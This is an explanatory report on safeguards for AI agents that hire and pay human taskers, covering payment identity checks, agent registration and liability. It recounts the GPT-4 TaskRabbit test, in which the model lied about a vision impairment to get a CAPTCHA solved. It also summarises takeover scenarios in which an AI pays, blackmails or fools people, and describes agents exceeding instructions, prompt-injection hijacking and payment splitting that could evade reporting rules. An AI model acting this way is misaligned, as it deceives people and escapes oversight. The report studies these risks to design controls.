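# Controls on payments and instructions from AI systems to people

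## How an AI system can pay or instruct a person

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as websites and payment accounts. Some of those websites are marketplaces for human labour, so an agent can find a stranger, tell them what to do and pay for the work. A person who carries out such a task, paid or unpaid, is a *tasker*. The four relevant kinds of safeguard are identity checks on the money and on the agent, disclosure that a task comes from an AI, rules on the platforms where agents hire, and legal liability for taskers.

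A test of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, made it widely known that an AI system could hire a person. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, early access to several versions of the model to find out whether it could copy itself and acquire resources unaided. ARC's testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether the client was a robot. Prompted by the testers to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker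 solved the puzzle.

The fuller transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had. The testers supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown), a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. They also chose the plan, telling the model at the start that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its job was to hire someone to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. The model wrote the job advert itself, offered $20, and had its account within about a quarter of an hour of the worker's first message. When the login page produced another CAPTCHA, the model proposed passing it to a copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker's question about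 robots came after the first of these extra puzzles. The worker accepted the answer, solved one more, and received five stars and a 10 per cent tip, although the CAPTCHA had timed out by then.

This is weak evidence of autonomy, and OpenAI reported that the versions tested were "ineffective" at copying themselves and gathering resources. The lie is somewhat better evidence, since nobody told the model to claim a disability, though the testers had already given it a false name. The worker's behavior can be taken at face value. The worker accepted a job from an unknown client for an odd purpose, grew suspicious, said so, and carried on after a few sentences of reassurance.

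The technical limits of that test no longer apply. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a study of criminal law, describes agents that message taskers, fill in the forms and make the final payment themselves once a user has given them a card number or login.

### The argument before there were agents

The idea is much older than the test. Yudkowsky (2008), a theorist of AI risk writing for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asked how a mind confined to computers might quickly act on the physical world. In his story, an AI far beyond human ability designs proteins, orders the matching DNA by email from commercial laboratories, and finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture produces the first stage of a molecular technology that soon needs no human help. Yudkowsky presented this as one route he had thought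 of, and guessed that it might take about a week. His more general point was that an AI that finds one path blocked will choose another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and emphasized the part people play in it. He listed social manipulation among the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* describes it as a way to escape human control and get support. Bostrom thought that a single compliant helper would probably be enough to finish the covert stage of a takeover. He also observed that recruiting one takes no superhuman skill. People persuade gullible strangers on the internet to follow simple instructions every day.

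Critics have mostly challenged other parts of the argument. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. However, in the *Transcript* of a question session with Yudkowsky on the podcast Bankless, a listener objects that even the doomsday scenario relies on humans to do the physical work, and calls this a huge hole. Yudkowsky's reply starts from a civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns (the mathematician), thinking 10,000 times faster than people and connected to the internet. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even a very large and fast-growing population of human-level AIs, acting only through the internet, would be cause for worry.

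These are all thought experiments, and none of them measures what an agent can do. But the listener's objection is more useful for designing controls than it may seem. An AI that still needs people to act for it is vulnerable when it tries to recruit them, and a safeguard at that point could work. The difficulty is that Bostrom's scenario needs only one person. Blocking 99 of every 100 hires would cripple a scheme that needs a workforce, but it might do little against a scheme that needs one helper and can keep asking.

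### The chain behind one errand

Most errands have nothing to do with takeovers. On the site RentAHuman, AI agents hire people directly. In February 2026, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described a listing there for collecting a registered package from a post office. Suppose a shopkeeper's agent posted a request like this.

The shopkeeper is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Krook compares the relation to that between a landlord and a letting agent, except that the AI's developer is also involved, because its standing instructions limit what the agent will do for anyone. The agent breaks the request into steps and soon needs an account on a hiring platform, which requires an email address, a password and usually a phone number. The shopkeeper would normally provide these.

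An AI agent also needs money that it can send. A *payment rail* is a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain (a shared public ledger of digital-currency payments). The agent uses the rail through a card number, a bank account or a *wallet*, which is an account for digital currency. With a custodial wallet, a company holds the cryptographic keys that authorise payments, and it can identify the customer and block them. With a self-custodied wallet, whoever has the keys controls the money without a company in between. The distinction matters because customer-identity law places its duties on companies.

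The platform shows the job to people nearby. Many platforms then use *escrow*, which means they collect the fee when someone accepts the job and hold it until the client or some other proof confirms that the work is finished. Escrow lets two strangers do business without either having to trust the other to go first. It also gives a third party, who holds the money, a few hours or days to look at the job and stop the payment. Finally, the tasker walks to the post office and collects the package.

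The test of 2023 had the same links, and each safeguard takes hold at a different one.

| Link | The package | The GPT-4 test | Safeguard that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Shopkeeper | ARC's testers | A credential that names who answers for the agent |
| Agent | The shopkeeper's AI agent | GPT-4 and its helper program | The same credential, stating what the agent may do |
| Account | Shopkeeper's login | A login supplied with the name "Mary Brown" | Platform rules on who may be a client |
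| Payment rail | Card or digital currency | Debit card with $250 | Identity checks on the money |
| Platform | Hiring site with escrow | TaskRabbit | Platform rules on jobs, volume and payment |
| Tasker | Someone nearby | The worker | Disclosure, before the person agrees |
| Act | Collecting the package | Opening an account, solving puzzles | Liability |

These controls may not have changed the outcome in 2023. The debit card presumably led back to whoever had obtained it, so an investigator with a reason to look could have traced the client, but only after the event. A platform that compared the name on the account with the name on the card might have noticed the name Mary Brown. A duty of disclosure would have required a truthful answer to the worker's question, which the model answered falsely, but the duty would have worked only if OpenAI had trained the model to obey it or the platform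 itself had labelled the client as an AI. Liability would probably have made no difference, since the job looked harmless to the worker.

### Four ways a chain can go wrong

A harmless chain and a harmful one can look the same to the tasker. Krook traces an agent's crimes to the user's intent, to misalignment (the agent departs from what its user wanted) or to an outsider's interference, and adds a scenario in which the user is anonymous. The safeguards apply differently to each of these four cases.

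When a criminal uses an AI agent to pay or instruct people, at least one person involved knows the purpose of the task. Identity checks target this person, who has a strong motive to evade them, for instance by working through a nominee (someone who lends their name, account or identity to another). The agent adds speed and scale to an old problem, and existing law already treats this person as the offender.

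An agent can exceed its instructions even when its principal is honest. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to get a package collected, and the agent pays a tasker to forge the signed authorisation that the post office requires. The card, account and credential are all valid, so checks on them don't detect the problem. These checks help afterwards, when the platform or the police need to know whom to contact and who can switch the agent off. Krook applies the term "responsibility gap" to this situation. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for harm by machines whose behaviour their makers could neither foresee nor control.

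A third party can also hijack an agent that is working properly, usually through prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a web page or message, and the agent follows it as though it came from the principal. The principal's money then pays the tasker, and the records show the principal's identity. Stronger proof of identity only makes the task look more legitimate, but it helps to limit what the agent may buy or how much it may spend.

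In the last case, nobody can reach the agent's principal. The user may have been anonymous from the start, or may have abandoned the software while it keeps running with funds in a self-custodied wallet. The only parties left to warn, sue or question are the platform, the tasker, and any company that converts the digital currency into money the tasker can spend.

The GPT-4 test does not fit neatly into any of the four cases. The testers wanted the model to hire someone and supplied the false name, but the model invented the disability itself. Real incidents will probably be mixed in the same way, which is a reason to be wary of a safeguard that works only once someone has established which case applies.

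### Why a person accepts

In each of these cases, the errand fails if nobody takes it, but the person who decides whether to take it is rarely the person harmed. Suppose the package contains goods bought with a stolen card. The tasker earns the fee, while a cardholder, bank or shop that the tasker will never meet bears the loss. People as a group, including taskers, would be better off if everyone refused such errands. But each person who accepts keeps the whole fee and bears almost none of the harm, and refusing achieves little when the agent can ask someone else. This conflict between individual and collective interest gets worse when an agent divides a harmful project into small jobs, because each tasker's share of the harm shrinks while the fee may not.

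A short inequality keeps the considerations apart. A person accepts a task when

*w* + *v* > *c* + *pF*

*w* is the pay and *v* is every other benefit, such as company, status, furthering a cause or the pleasure of helping. *v* also includes avoiding a threatened harm by complying. On the other side of the condition, *c* is the effort plus the moral cost of doing the task, *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* is the size of the punishment, in the same units as the pay. All of these are as the tasker sees them. The condition is this report's own simplification for keeping track of the arguments, and no study has fitted it to data on taskers.

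The formula has no term for harm to others. Harm can affect the decision only through conscience, which is part of *c*, or through the law, which sets *pF*. In an invented example, a job pays $50 with no other benefit, and the tasker's effort and scruple together count for $20 against it. The tasker accepts unless the expected penalty exceeds $30. If one such tasker in a thousand is punished, the penalty must feel worse than losing $30,000 to deter them. If the agent raises its offer to $100, that threshold rises to $80,000. When *p* is that small, an agent with money to spend can offset a severe penalty with a fairly small increase in pay. A tasker who suspects nothing puts *p* at zero and feels no scruple, so *F* has no effect and only the effort counts against the pay.

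Identity checks on payments affect *w* by making it harder for the pay to arrive, and they also raise *p* because a payment in a real name leaves a trail. A credential for the agent raises the risk mainly for the principal, who is outside the inequality. It affects the tasker's *p* only if investigators who find the principal are likely to find the tasker too. Disclosure affects *c* and the tasker's estimate of *p*, since a person who knows that the client is a machine may ask harder questions. It could also raise or lower *v*, because some people will find the job more interesting and others will feel less inclined to do a favour. Liability sets *F*, and it raises *p* if the authorities enforce it. Platform rules can have a little of each of these effects, but they mainly affect whether the tasker sees the offer in the first place.

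That earlier effect matters because the inequality describes one person, and an agent can approach many. If each person independently accepts with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* people accepts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2 per cent and the agent asks a hundred people, that chance is about 87 per cent. Halving everyone's willingness, which would be a remarkable success for a warning label or a new offence, would reduce it to about 63 per cent. Limiting the agent to ten requests, with willingness unchanged, would reduce it to about 18 per cent.

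## The case for identity checks on the money

An agent that asks a hundred people for help may need only one to accept, but it also has to pay that person. Suppose the platform takes the fee into escrow before work starts, and there is an even chance that a payment company blocks the agent's account by then. In the earlier example, the chance that somebody accepts and the money arrives falls from about 87 per cent to about 43 per cent, whereas halving everyone's willingness to accept reduced it only to 63 per cent. Asking more people doesn't help the agent much, because every request depends on the same account, and one firm can stop every hire by blocking it. Even with a thousand requests, the chance can't exceed one half. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the agent can easily switch accounts or recruit without money.

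Supporters also argue that these checks are practical. Millions of people could take a task, but far fewer firms move money, and most of those firms already have regulators and compliance staff. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reports an official US estimate that new identity rules for stablecoins would at first cover only about 50 issuers. (A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar.) Payment firms also keep records, in the US generally for five years, so an investigator can trace a client long after the task is finished. The firms can often freeze money that the agent has not yet spent.

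### What payment firms already have to do

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require financial firms to establish who their customers are. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit and four banking regulators, explains the American version. Before opening an account, a bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. It verifies these details until it can reasonably believe it knows the person's true identity. It also keeps the records and checks the name against government lists of suspected terrorists.

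Money transmitters, firms that move money for other people, have lighter duties than banks. They need procedures for verifying customers, but not a full identification programme. They must collect identifying information on transfers over $3,000, and sometimes verify it. US law currently puts stablecoin issuers in this category.

After the account opens, the firm monitors it for payments it wouldn't expect from that customer and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. The usual US reporting thresholds have long been $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money transmitters, although firms may report smaller sums. Monitoring could help most when an agent divides a harmful project into small jobs. Each tasker sees only one piece, but the bank might see forty payments to strangers in an afternoon from an account that normally buys inventory for a shop. But the bank doesn't see what those people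 did, and a busy agent doing harmless work could produce the same pattern.

The published figures measure how much firms report, not how much crime they stop. According to a proposal that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued with FinCEN in April 2026, FinCEN received about 55,000 suspicious-activity reports between January 2015 and November 2025 that named a specific stablecoin.

Sanctions screening is a separate duty. Firms compare customers, counterparties and known wallet addresses with official lists, and they must block or reject prohibited payments. In the US this applies to payments of any size, even $20 for an errand. But screening only catches people and addresses that a government has already listed, so it is unlikely to catch an ordinary criminal with a new agent.

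The *travel rule* requires the sender's firm to pass details of the sender and recipient to the recipient's firm, so an investigator who starts from either end can find the other. The US rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for certain cross-border transfers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026) reports that they dropped the plan on 6 November 2026, leaving the existing rule in place. According to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026), FinCEN had originally argued that criminals were moving illicit funds in smaller and smaller amounts, while the advocacy group Coin Center objected on privacy grounds.

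A payment as small as the $20 job in the GPT-4 test would have fallen below both thresholds. In the European Union, by contrast, the travel rule for digital currency has had no minimum since the end of 2024, so a crypto firm sending even $20 to another must include the sender's and recipient's details. For small payments in the US, most of the value of identity checks comes from the check at account opening, because the duties that depend on the amount rarely apply.

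### Who the customer is when an agent pays

An AI agent cannot be the customer under these rules. FinCEN's regulations define a person to include individuals, companies and other bodies with legal personality, and no country's law gives software that status. Under the stablecoin proposal, an individual who opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, is the customer. The same reasoning would make a shopkeeper who opens an account for an AI agent the customer, though the proposal's example is a club, not software.

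If the shopkeeper's agent pays with the shopkeeper's card or bank account, the bank has already checked the shopkeeper and has no separate duty to check the agent. The agent is legally closer to a web browser than to an employee with a company card. European and British rules usually require the payer to authenticate an electronic payment with two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone. An agent acting alone cannot easily provide these unless the shopkeeper has approved the arrangement in advance. Payment records will normally lead to the shopkeeper, even if an outsider has hijacked the agent.

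With a custodial wallet, the customer is whoever opened the account at the wallet company. That may be the shopkeeper, or a start-up that runs agents for thousands of shopkeepers and gives each one a balance inside a single account. In the second case, the wallet company knows who the start-up is, but only the start-up knows who the shopkeepers are. To fill this gap, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, suggest that the person deploying the agent prove their identity at the outset and that the company operating the infrastructure monitor the payments. This is their reading of what international guidance implies, and no regulator has adopted it as a rule for agents.

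A self-custodied wallet has no customer because it is not an account with a firm. The stablecoin proposal states explicitly that somebody who merely holds a coin or transfers it through its smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) does not become the issuer's customer. FinCEN and the banking regulators reasoned that any other rule would oblige issuers to identify users all over the world, which they thought would be nearly impossible and might cripple the industry. So if the agent and the tasker both use self-custodied wallets, a $40 payment can pass between them without any firm having to identify either one.

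Firms are involved again when money enters or leaves this system. The shopkeeper probably bought the coins at an exchange, which knows who the shopkeeper is and recorded the address it sent them to. The tasker may sell the coins at another exchange, which knows who the tasker is. Since the blockchain shows the transfers in between, an investigator can sometimes connect the shopkeeper to the tasker. But the tasker's exchange has checked the identity of the person who was paid, and the client may still be identified only by a string of characters. Identity checks at exchanges therefore raise *p*, the tasker's chance of punishment in the earlier inequality, more reliably than they expose the person behind the agent.

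A self-custodied wallet also gives its holder less control than the name suggests. OFAC explains that some issuers can bar a wallet address from using their coin, which stops the holder from moving or redeeming it. Some can also destroy the coins at that address and issue replacements elsewhere, for example to return money to a victim. The US stablecoin law of 2025, the GENIUS Act, requires licensed issuers to be technically able to obey lawful orders. The proposal of April 2026 would also require issuers to maintain the ability to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*.

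The US government does pursue large sums held in stablecoins. In June 2025 the Department of Justice filed to seize more than $225 million in stablecoins that it linked to investment fraud. A $40 payment for an errand is much harder to freeze, because somebody has to identify the address while it still holds the money, and stablecoin payments settle quickly. Freezing is therefore more promising against an agent with a large balance and a long list of planned hires than against one that needs a single package collected. It also doesn't work with digital currencies such as bitcoin, because they have no issuer to freeze the funds.

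| | Card or bank account | Custodial wallet | Self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal customer | The principal | Whoever opened the account, perhaps a company running many agents | Nobody |
| Whose identity a firm checks | The principal's | The account holder's | None at the wallet; exchanges check their own customers |
| Who can stop the money | Bank or card network | Wallet company, and often the coin's issuer | The coin's issuer, if it has one with that power |

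Mao and colleagues also ask whether an agent that makes large-scale payments could count as an unregistered money services business, the US category that includes money transmitters. The answer probably depends on whose money the agent is sending. FinCEN's 2013 guidance treats someone who spends virtual currency on goods or services for themselves as a user, who need not register. A shopkeeper who pays for an errand through an agent seems to be in the same position. But a service that accepts money from many people and has its agents send it on to others looks much more like a money transmitter, and operating as one without registering is a crime.

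The agent can't register, so the duty would have to fall on whoever operates the service. Mao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from international guidance. This helps supporters of payment checks because it makes one company with an address responsible for many anonymous programs, but it doesn't help them when the operator has disappeared.

### What the agent payment schemes prove

Knowing who holds an account doesn't show whether that holder approved a particular payment. Several companies have designed schemes to record that approval, and the schemes differ in whether they identify a person, a program or only a cryptographic key.

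The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started x402, a way to make payments within ordinary web traffic. As Mao and colleagues describe it, an agent requests something that costs money, and the website responds with the standard code 402, "Payment Required", and instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. It usually pays in stablecoins by signing a message that specifies the amount, the two wallet addresses and the period in which the payment is valid. Another party can then submit this message to the blockchain. The signature proves that whoever controls the paying wallet's key approved the payment, but it doesn't show who that is.

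Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, records more of the principal's wishes, using signed statements called mandates. If the shopkeeper is present, they sign the final basket and price. Otherwise, they sign conditions in advance, such as a spending limit, and the agent can buy within them. A further record shows the card network and bank that an agent took part. The signature comes from the user's side, but AP2 relies on the bank or wallet company behind the payment to have established the user's legal identity. If the payment comes from a self-custodied wallet, the mandate may again lead only to a key.

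Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps shops tell a genuine shopping agent from a hostile bot. The agent signs its messages to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the keys of agents that Visa has approved. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer. The signature identifies the software, and Visa's approval links the software to the company responsible for it, so the scheme resembles the "know your agent" proposals for registering agents. The human customer's identity comes from the card account.

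| Scheme | What the signature shows | What it identifies | Where a checked identity comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | The key holder approved this payment | A key | A wallet company or exchange, if the holder used one |
| AP2 | The user approved this purchase, or limits for it | A user's credential | The bank or wallet company |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent is making this request | A piece of software and its operator | The card issuer |

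Of the three, AP2 would be the most useful when an agent exceeds an honest principal's instructions. If the shopkeeper had signed a mandate for one package collection at no more than $40, a $90 payment for a forged authorisation would fall outside it. The bank could refuse the payment, or the shopkeeper could later prove that nobody had approved it. But the payment would pass if the agent described the forgery as "collection services" and kept the price under $40. A mandate can limit the amount and the stated purpose, but none of these schemes checks whether the job is lawful. Adoption was also limited in early 2026. Mao and colleagues found that x402 had early users but no formal standard, and that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation.

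### Checking the rules during the payment

Regulators and banks often worry that instant payments leave no time for checks. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) tries to solve this by making the checks a condition of payment. Its demonstration has three agents, one for the buyer, one for the seller and a compliance agent between them. The buyer's agent signs an x402-style payment authorisation. The compliance agent then submits the authorisation to a smart contract instead of sending the money directly. The contract tests it against rules on sanctions and the source of the funds, returns a pass, a fail or a "pending", and records the outcome on the blockchain.

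See and Tan ran two scenarios. In one, the payment met all the conditions and settled at once. In the other, it exceeded the threshold above which the buyer had to show where the money came from, so the contract held it. The compliance agent proposed splitting the payment in two. The first part met the existing conditions and went through, while the rest waited in escrow. The compliance agent released the rest when the buyer submitted the required evidence.

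This shows that the design can work when the parties cooperate, but See and Tan report no error rates or processing times and didn't test the system against anyone trying to deceive it. The second scenario needs particular care because people also avoid reporting rules by splitting a payment to keep part of it below a threshold. Here the split is defensible because the system links the two parts and locks up the second. An agent that learned to split payments without those safeguards could use the method to evade the rule.

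The design would suit a hiring platform whose escrow already leaves time for checks. However, it only works if the payment goes through the special contract, and the checks cover sanctions and the origin of the money, not the task. A forger with a legitimate salary and no sanctions history would pass both. Tan works at Singapore's media and technology regulator and See at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, but they state that the views in the paper are their own, not an official position.

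### Which rules are in force

As of December 2026, the checks that apply to banks, card issuers and money transmitters are established law in most of the world, but much of the US regulation that would apply to stablecoins is not yet final. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its own stablecoin rule in October, when other agencies had only proposed the rules on anti-money-laundering, sanctions and customer identification (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Treasury sent its anti-money-laundering rule to the White House for final approval (Keely, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, 2026). Troutman Pepper Locke expects the customer-identification rule in 2027, with another twelve months for firms to comply.

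The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards that take effect through national law. They place duties on financial firms and crypto companies but generally don't cover direct transfers between two self-custodied wallets. FATF encourages governments to assess the risk from such transfers and supervise the firms at either end.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
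|---|---|
| US identity checks by banks; $3,000 travel rule; sanctions duties | In force |
| US customer identification by stablecoin issuers | Proposed in June 2026 |
| US anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes for stablecoin issuers | Proposed in April 2026; with the White House since November |
| US records and reports on transfers involving self-custodied wallets | Proposed in 2020; withdrawn in October 2026 |
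| EU travel rule for digital currency, with no minimum amount | In force since December 2024 |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, banning anonymous accounts at crypto firms | Adopted in 2024; applies from July 2027 |
| UK travel rule for crypto firms | In force since September 2023 |

The EU rules leave self-custodied wallets legal but impose duties on the firms that deal with them. A European exchange must obtain the sender's details when its customer receives money from such a wallet, and above €1,000 it must also assess whether the customer controls the wallet. In the US, FinCEN (2026) announced on 5 October that it was withdrawing a similar proposal on "unhosted" wallets, its term for self-custodied ones, as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda.

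That withdrawal matters less for small errands than for large transfers. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*, the proposal would have required firms to keep records of transactions above $3,000 and to report those above $10,000. It would have helped investigators find a principal who loaded an agent's wallet with a large sum, but it would not have covered a $40 payment to a tasker. For a payment of that size from a self-custodied wallet, the US relies on the exchange where somebody bought the coins, the exchange where the tasker sells them, and an issuer that may be able to freeze them in between.

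## The case for registering the agent

Payment checks identify only the account holder, even when that is a start-up running agents for thousands of shopkeepers. Supporters of registration also want a record of each agent, because agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. A "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" appears in the logs, but nobody claims it, and some of the other agents no longer exist. Even if a bank had verified the householder's identity perfectly, that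 would not have helped anyone find out what happened.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the word "replicant" for an agent created by another agent. Nobody currently has to register a replicant or record the authority it acts under, and the person legally responsible may not know it exists. Many companies don't even tell their existing agents apart. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own. In 45.6 per cent, agents used shared API keys, which are passwords for software. Two agents with the same key could each hire a tasker and appear under the same name in the log.

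### What to record about an agent

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for *instances* of AI systems, such as a single chat session, as well as for the underlying model. They compared this to aviation, where people need information about a particular Boeing 747 as well as about the type. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up its safety certificates, and after an incident an investigator could find out whom to contact or who could shut the system down. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting real people, both of which an agent does when it hires a tasker.

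"Know your agent" (KYA) proposals set out what someone should establish before letting an agent act. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides this into five checks. The table applies them to a shopkeeper's agent that is trying to hire a courier.

| Check | Question | In the courier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | The company that runs the agent, and the shopkeeper |
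| Capability | What can the agent technically do? | Post jobs and send payments |
| Authority | What may it do? | Hire couriers for up to $40 each |
| Provenance | Which instruction, data and tools led to this action? | The shopkeeper's request and the agent's steps since then |
| Recourse | Who can stop the action, dispute it or put it right? | A named person who can cancel the job and withdraw the agent's permission |

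Gong emphasizes the difference between capability and authority, since an agent may be able to spend $500 when its principal has allowed only $40. A signed payment mandate like AP2's would cover much of the authority check, but it wouldn't give the courier platform someone to call when something goes wrong. Gong also wants the checks to continue after approval, since an agent may switch models or gain new tools.

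A register can also fill up with useless entries. The ERC-8004 standard lets people register agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Gong cites research that found many of the entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

### A company for agents to run

The most ambitious design is the *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, proposed by Arbel and colleagues. Humans would own the company and AI agents would run it. It could hold money, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It is meant to provide two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, understood as a lasting group of programs with the same goals, so that the law can penalise it directly.

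Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because an owner may take reasonable care and still fail to foresee what an agent does. When an employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee and not only the employer, because the employee was in the best position to prevent it. But a penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour.

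The A-corp is supposed to solve this without anyone having to work out what an AI's goals are. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, where a court could seize them. An agent with the company's master key would have a reason to avoid fines, and to share control only with agents it trusts to pursue the same ends. A company whose agents pursued conflicting goals would waste its money and fail, so the surviving companies would tend to behave like single agents. This reasoning depends on AI agents responding to legal costs roughly as firms do. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation with real language models, but they report no measurements from it.

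The owner would register the A-corp and disclose their own identity. Under the full version of the proposal, any agent taking economically significant actions would need a valid registration and would have to present its credentials, which businesses and platforms would have to verify, much as banks verify customers. A business that failed to do so might share liability for harm the agent caused, and anyone presenting forged credentials could face prosecution. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would fail because some agents would lie and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with. Some of the people harmed, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, would also have had no chance to choose a registered agent.

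The other party to a transaction would see a valid credential for a numbered A-corp and the limits of the agent's authority, but not normally the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid but the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. This anonymity is hard to reconcile with their requirement that changes of ownership go on the public record. If anyone can search that record by company number, anyone can find the owner.

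A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields. Arbel and colleagues suggest finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure, activities such as driving that inevitably affect strangers, and industries where one side knows much more than the other. Collecting a package doesn't clearly belong to any of these, so the lighter version could exempt most errands that agents give to taskers.

Some scholars object to the whole idea of a company run by AI. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses, on the grounds that such businesses would mostly be useful for crime and could register wherever regulation was weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could make registration a condition of access to its markets and computing power. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026),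 argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have a human owner, but that owner might know very little about its decisions.

### From a package to a person

Suppose the shopkeeper owns an A-corp and its main agent holds the master key. The agent creates a helper to arrange a package collection and gives it a *token*, a signed digital permission to hire couriers for up to $40 until Friday. The steps below adapt Arbel and colleagues' design to a hiring platform with escrow.

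| Step | What the platform checks | What it logs |
|---|---|---|
| The helper posts the job | Whether the token's signature matches the A-corp's public key in the register | The token, the A-corp's number, the time and the job description |
| A courier accepts $35 | Whether the token covers this kind of job, amount and date | The price and the courier's account |
| The courier delivers the package | Whether there is proof of delivery | The proof and the payment from escrow |

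If the helper had offered $90, the check would have failed automatically, as it does when a card payment exceeds the cardholder's limit.

Two weeks later, the police find that the package contained goods bought with a stolen card. The courier shows them the job, and the platform gives them the token from its log. They trace the token to the main agent's master key, and the register links that key to the A-corp and its owner. They can do this even though the helper ceased to exist on Friday, and without deciding whether the helper and the main agent were the same AI. The A-corp also can't argue that the helper exceeded its role, because the law would treat anything done with the helper's credentials as the company's own act.

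The police now have the shopkeeper's name, but the token would look the same whether the shopkeeper ordered the goods knowingly, the main agent found a suspiciously cheap supplier by itself, or an outsider hijacked the helper. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the provenance record from Gong's list, which the A-corp's own agents might be keeping.

### Proof that a human stands behind the agent

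Proof-of-person schemes try to show that a unique human is behind an agent, often without revealing who that human is. World, an identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, gives people a digital credential after scanning their irises, which is meant to prevent anyone from getting a second credential. World's AgentKit lets an agent show that a person with such a credential backs it. These schemes can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement such as "I hold a valid credential" without revealing the data behind it.

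Registration would be most useful for enforcing limits. An operator with ten agents could get around the earlier limit of ten requests by sending ten from each, raising the chance of finding a willing tasker from about 18 per cent back to 87 per cent. If the platform knows that one person operates all ten agents, it can apply a single limit to them together.

The proof doesn't show that this person knows about the task or approves of it. Somebody might link an agent to their credential in January, and in June the agent might hire a courier for a purpose that person has never heard of. The proof would still be valid, as it would if an attacker had hijacked the agent or the person had lent their credential to someone else. If the scheme hides the person's name, a platform can refuse their next agent, but the police may have nobody to question. The A-corp, by contrast, leads to a named owner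 but doesn't by itself stop that owner from registering several companies.

### What the technology and standards lack

Arbel and colleagues describe the technology for A-corps as "already mature and widely deployed", which is fair for a single signature or a single revocable permission, since companies use these every day. But Otsuka and colleagues, who reviewed about 80 sources, found no deployed system that could prove which human had authorised an action after three or four agents had passed the job along. The courier example had only one handover, inside one company. If the helper had passed the job to another firm's agent, which then hired a third, investigators would have had to match logs from several organisations, and no common standard makes those logs compatible.

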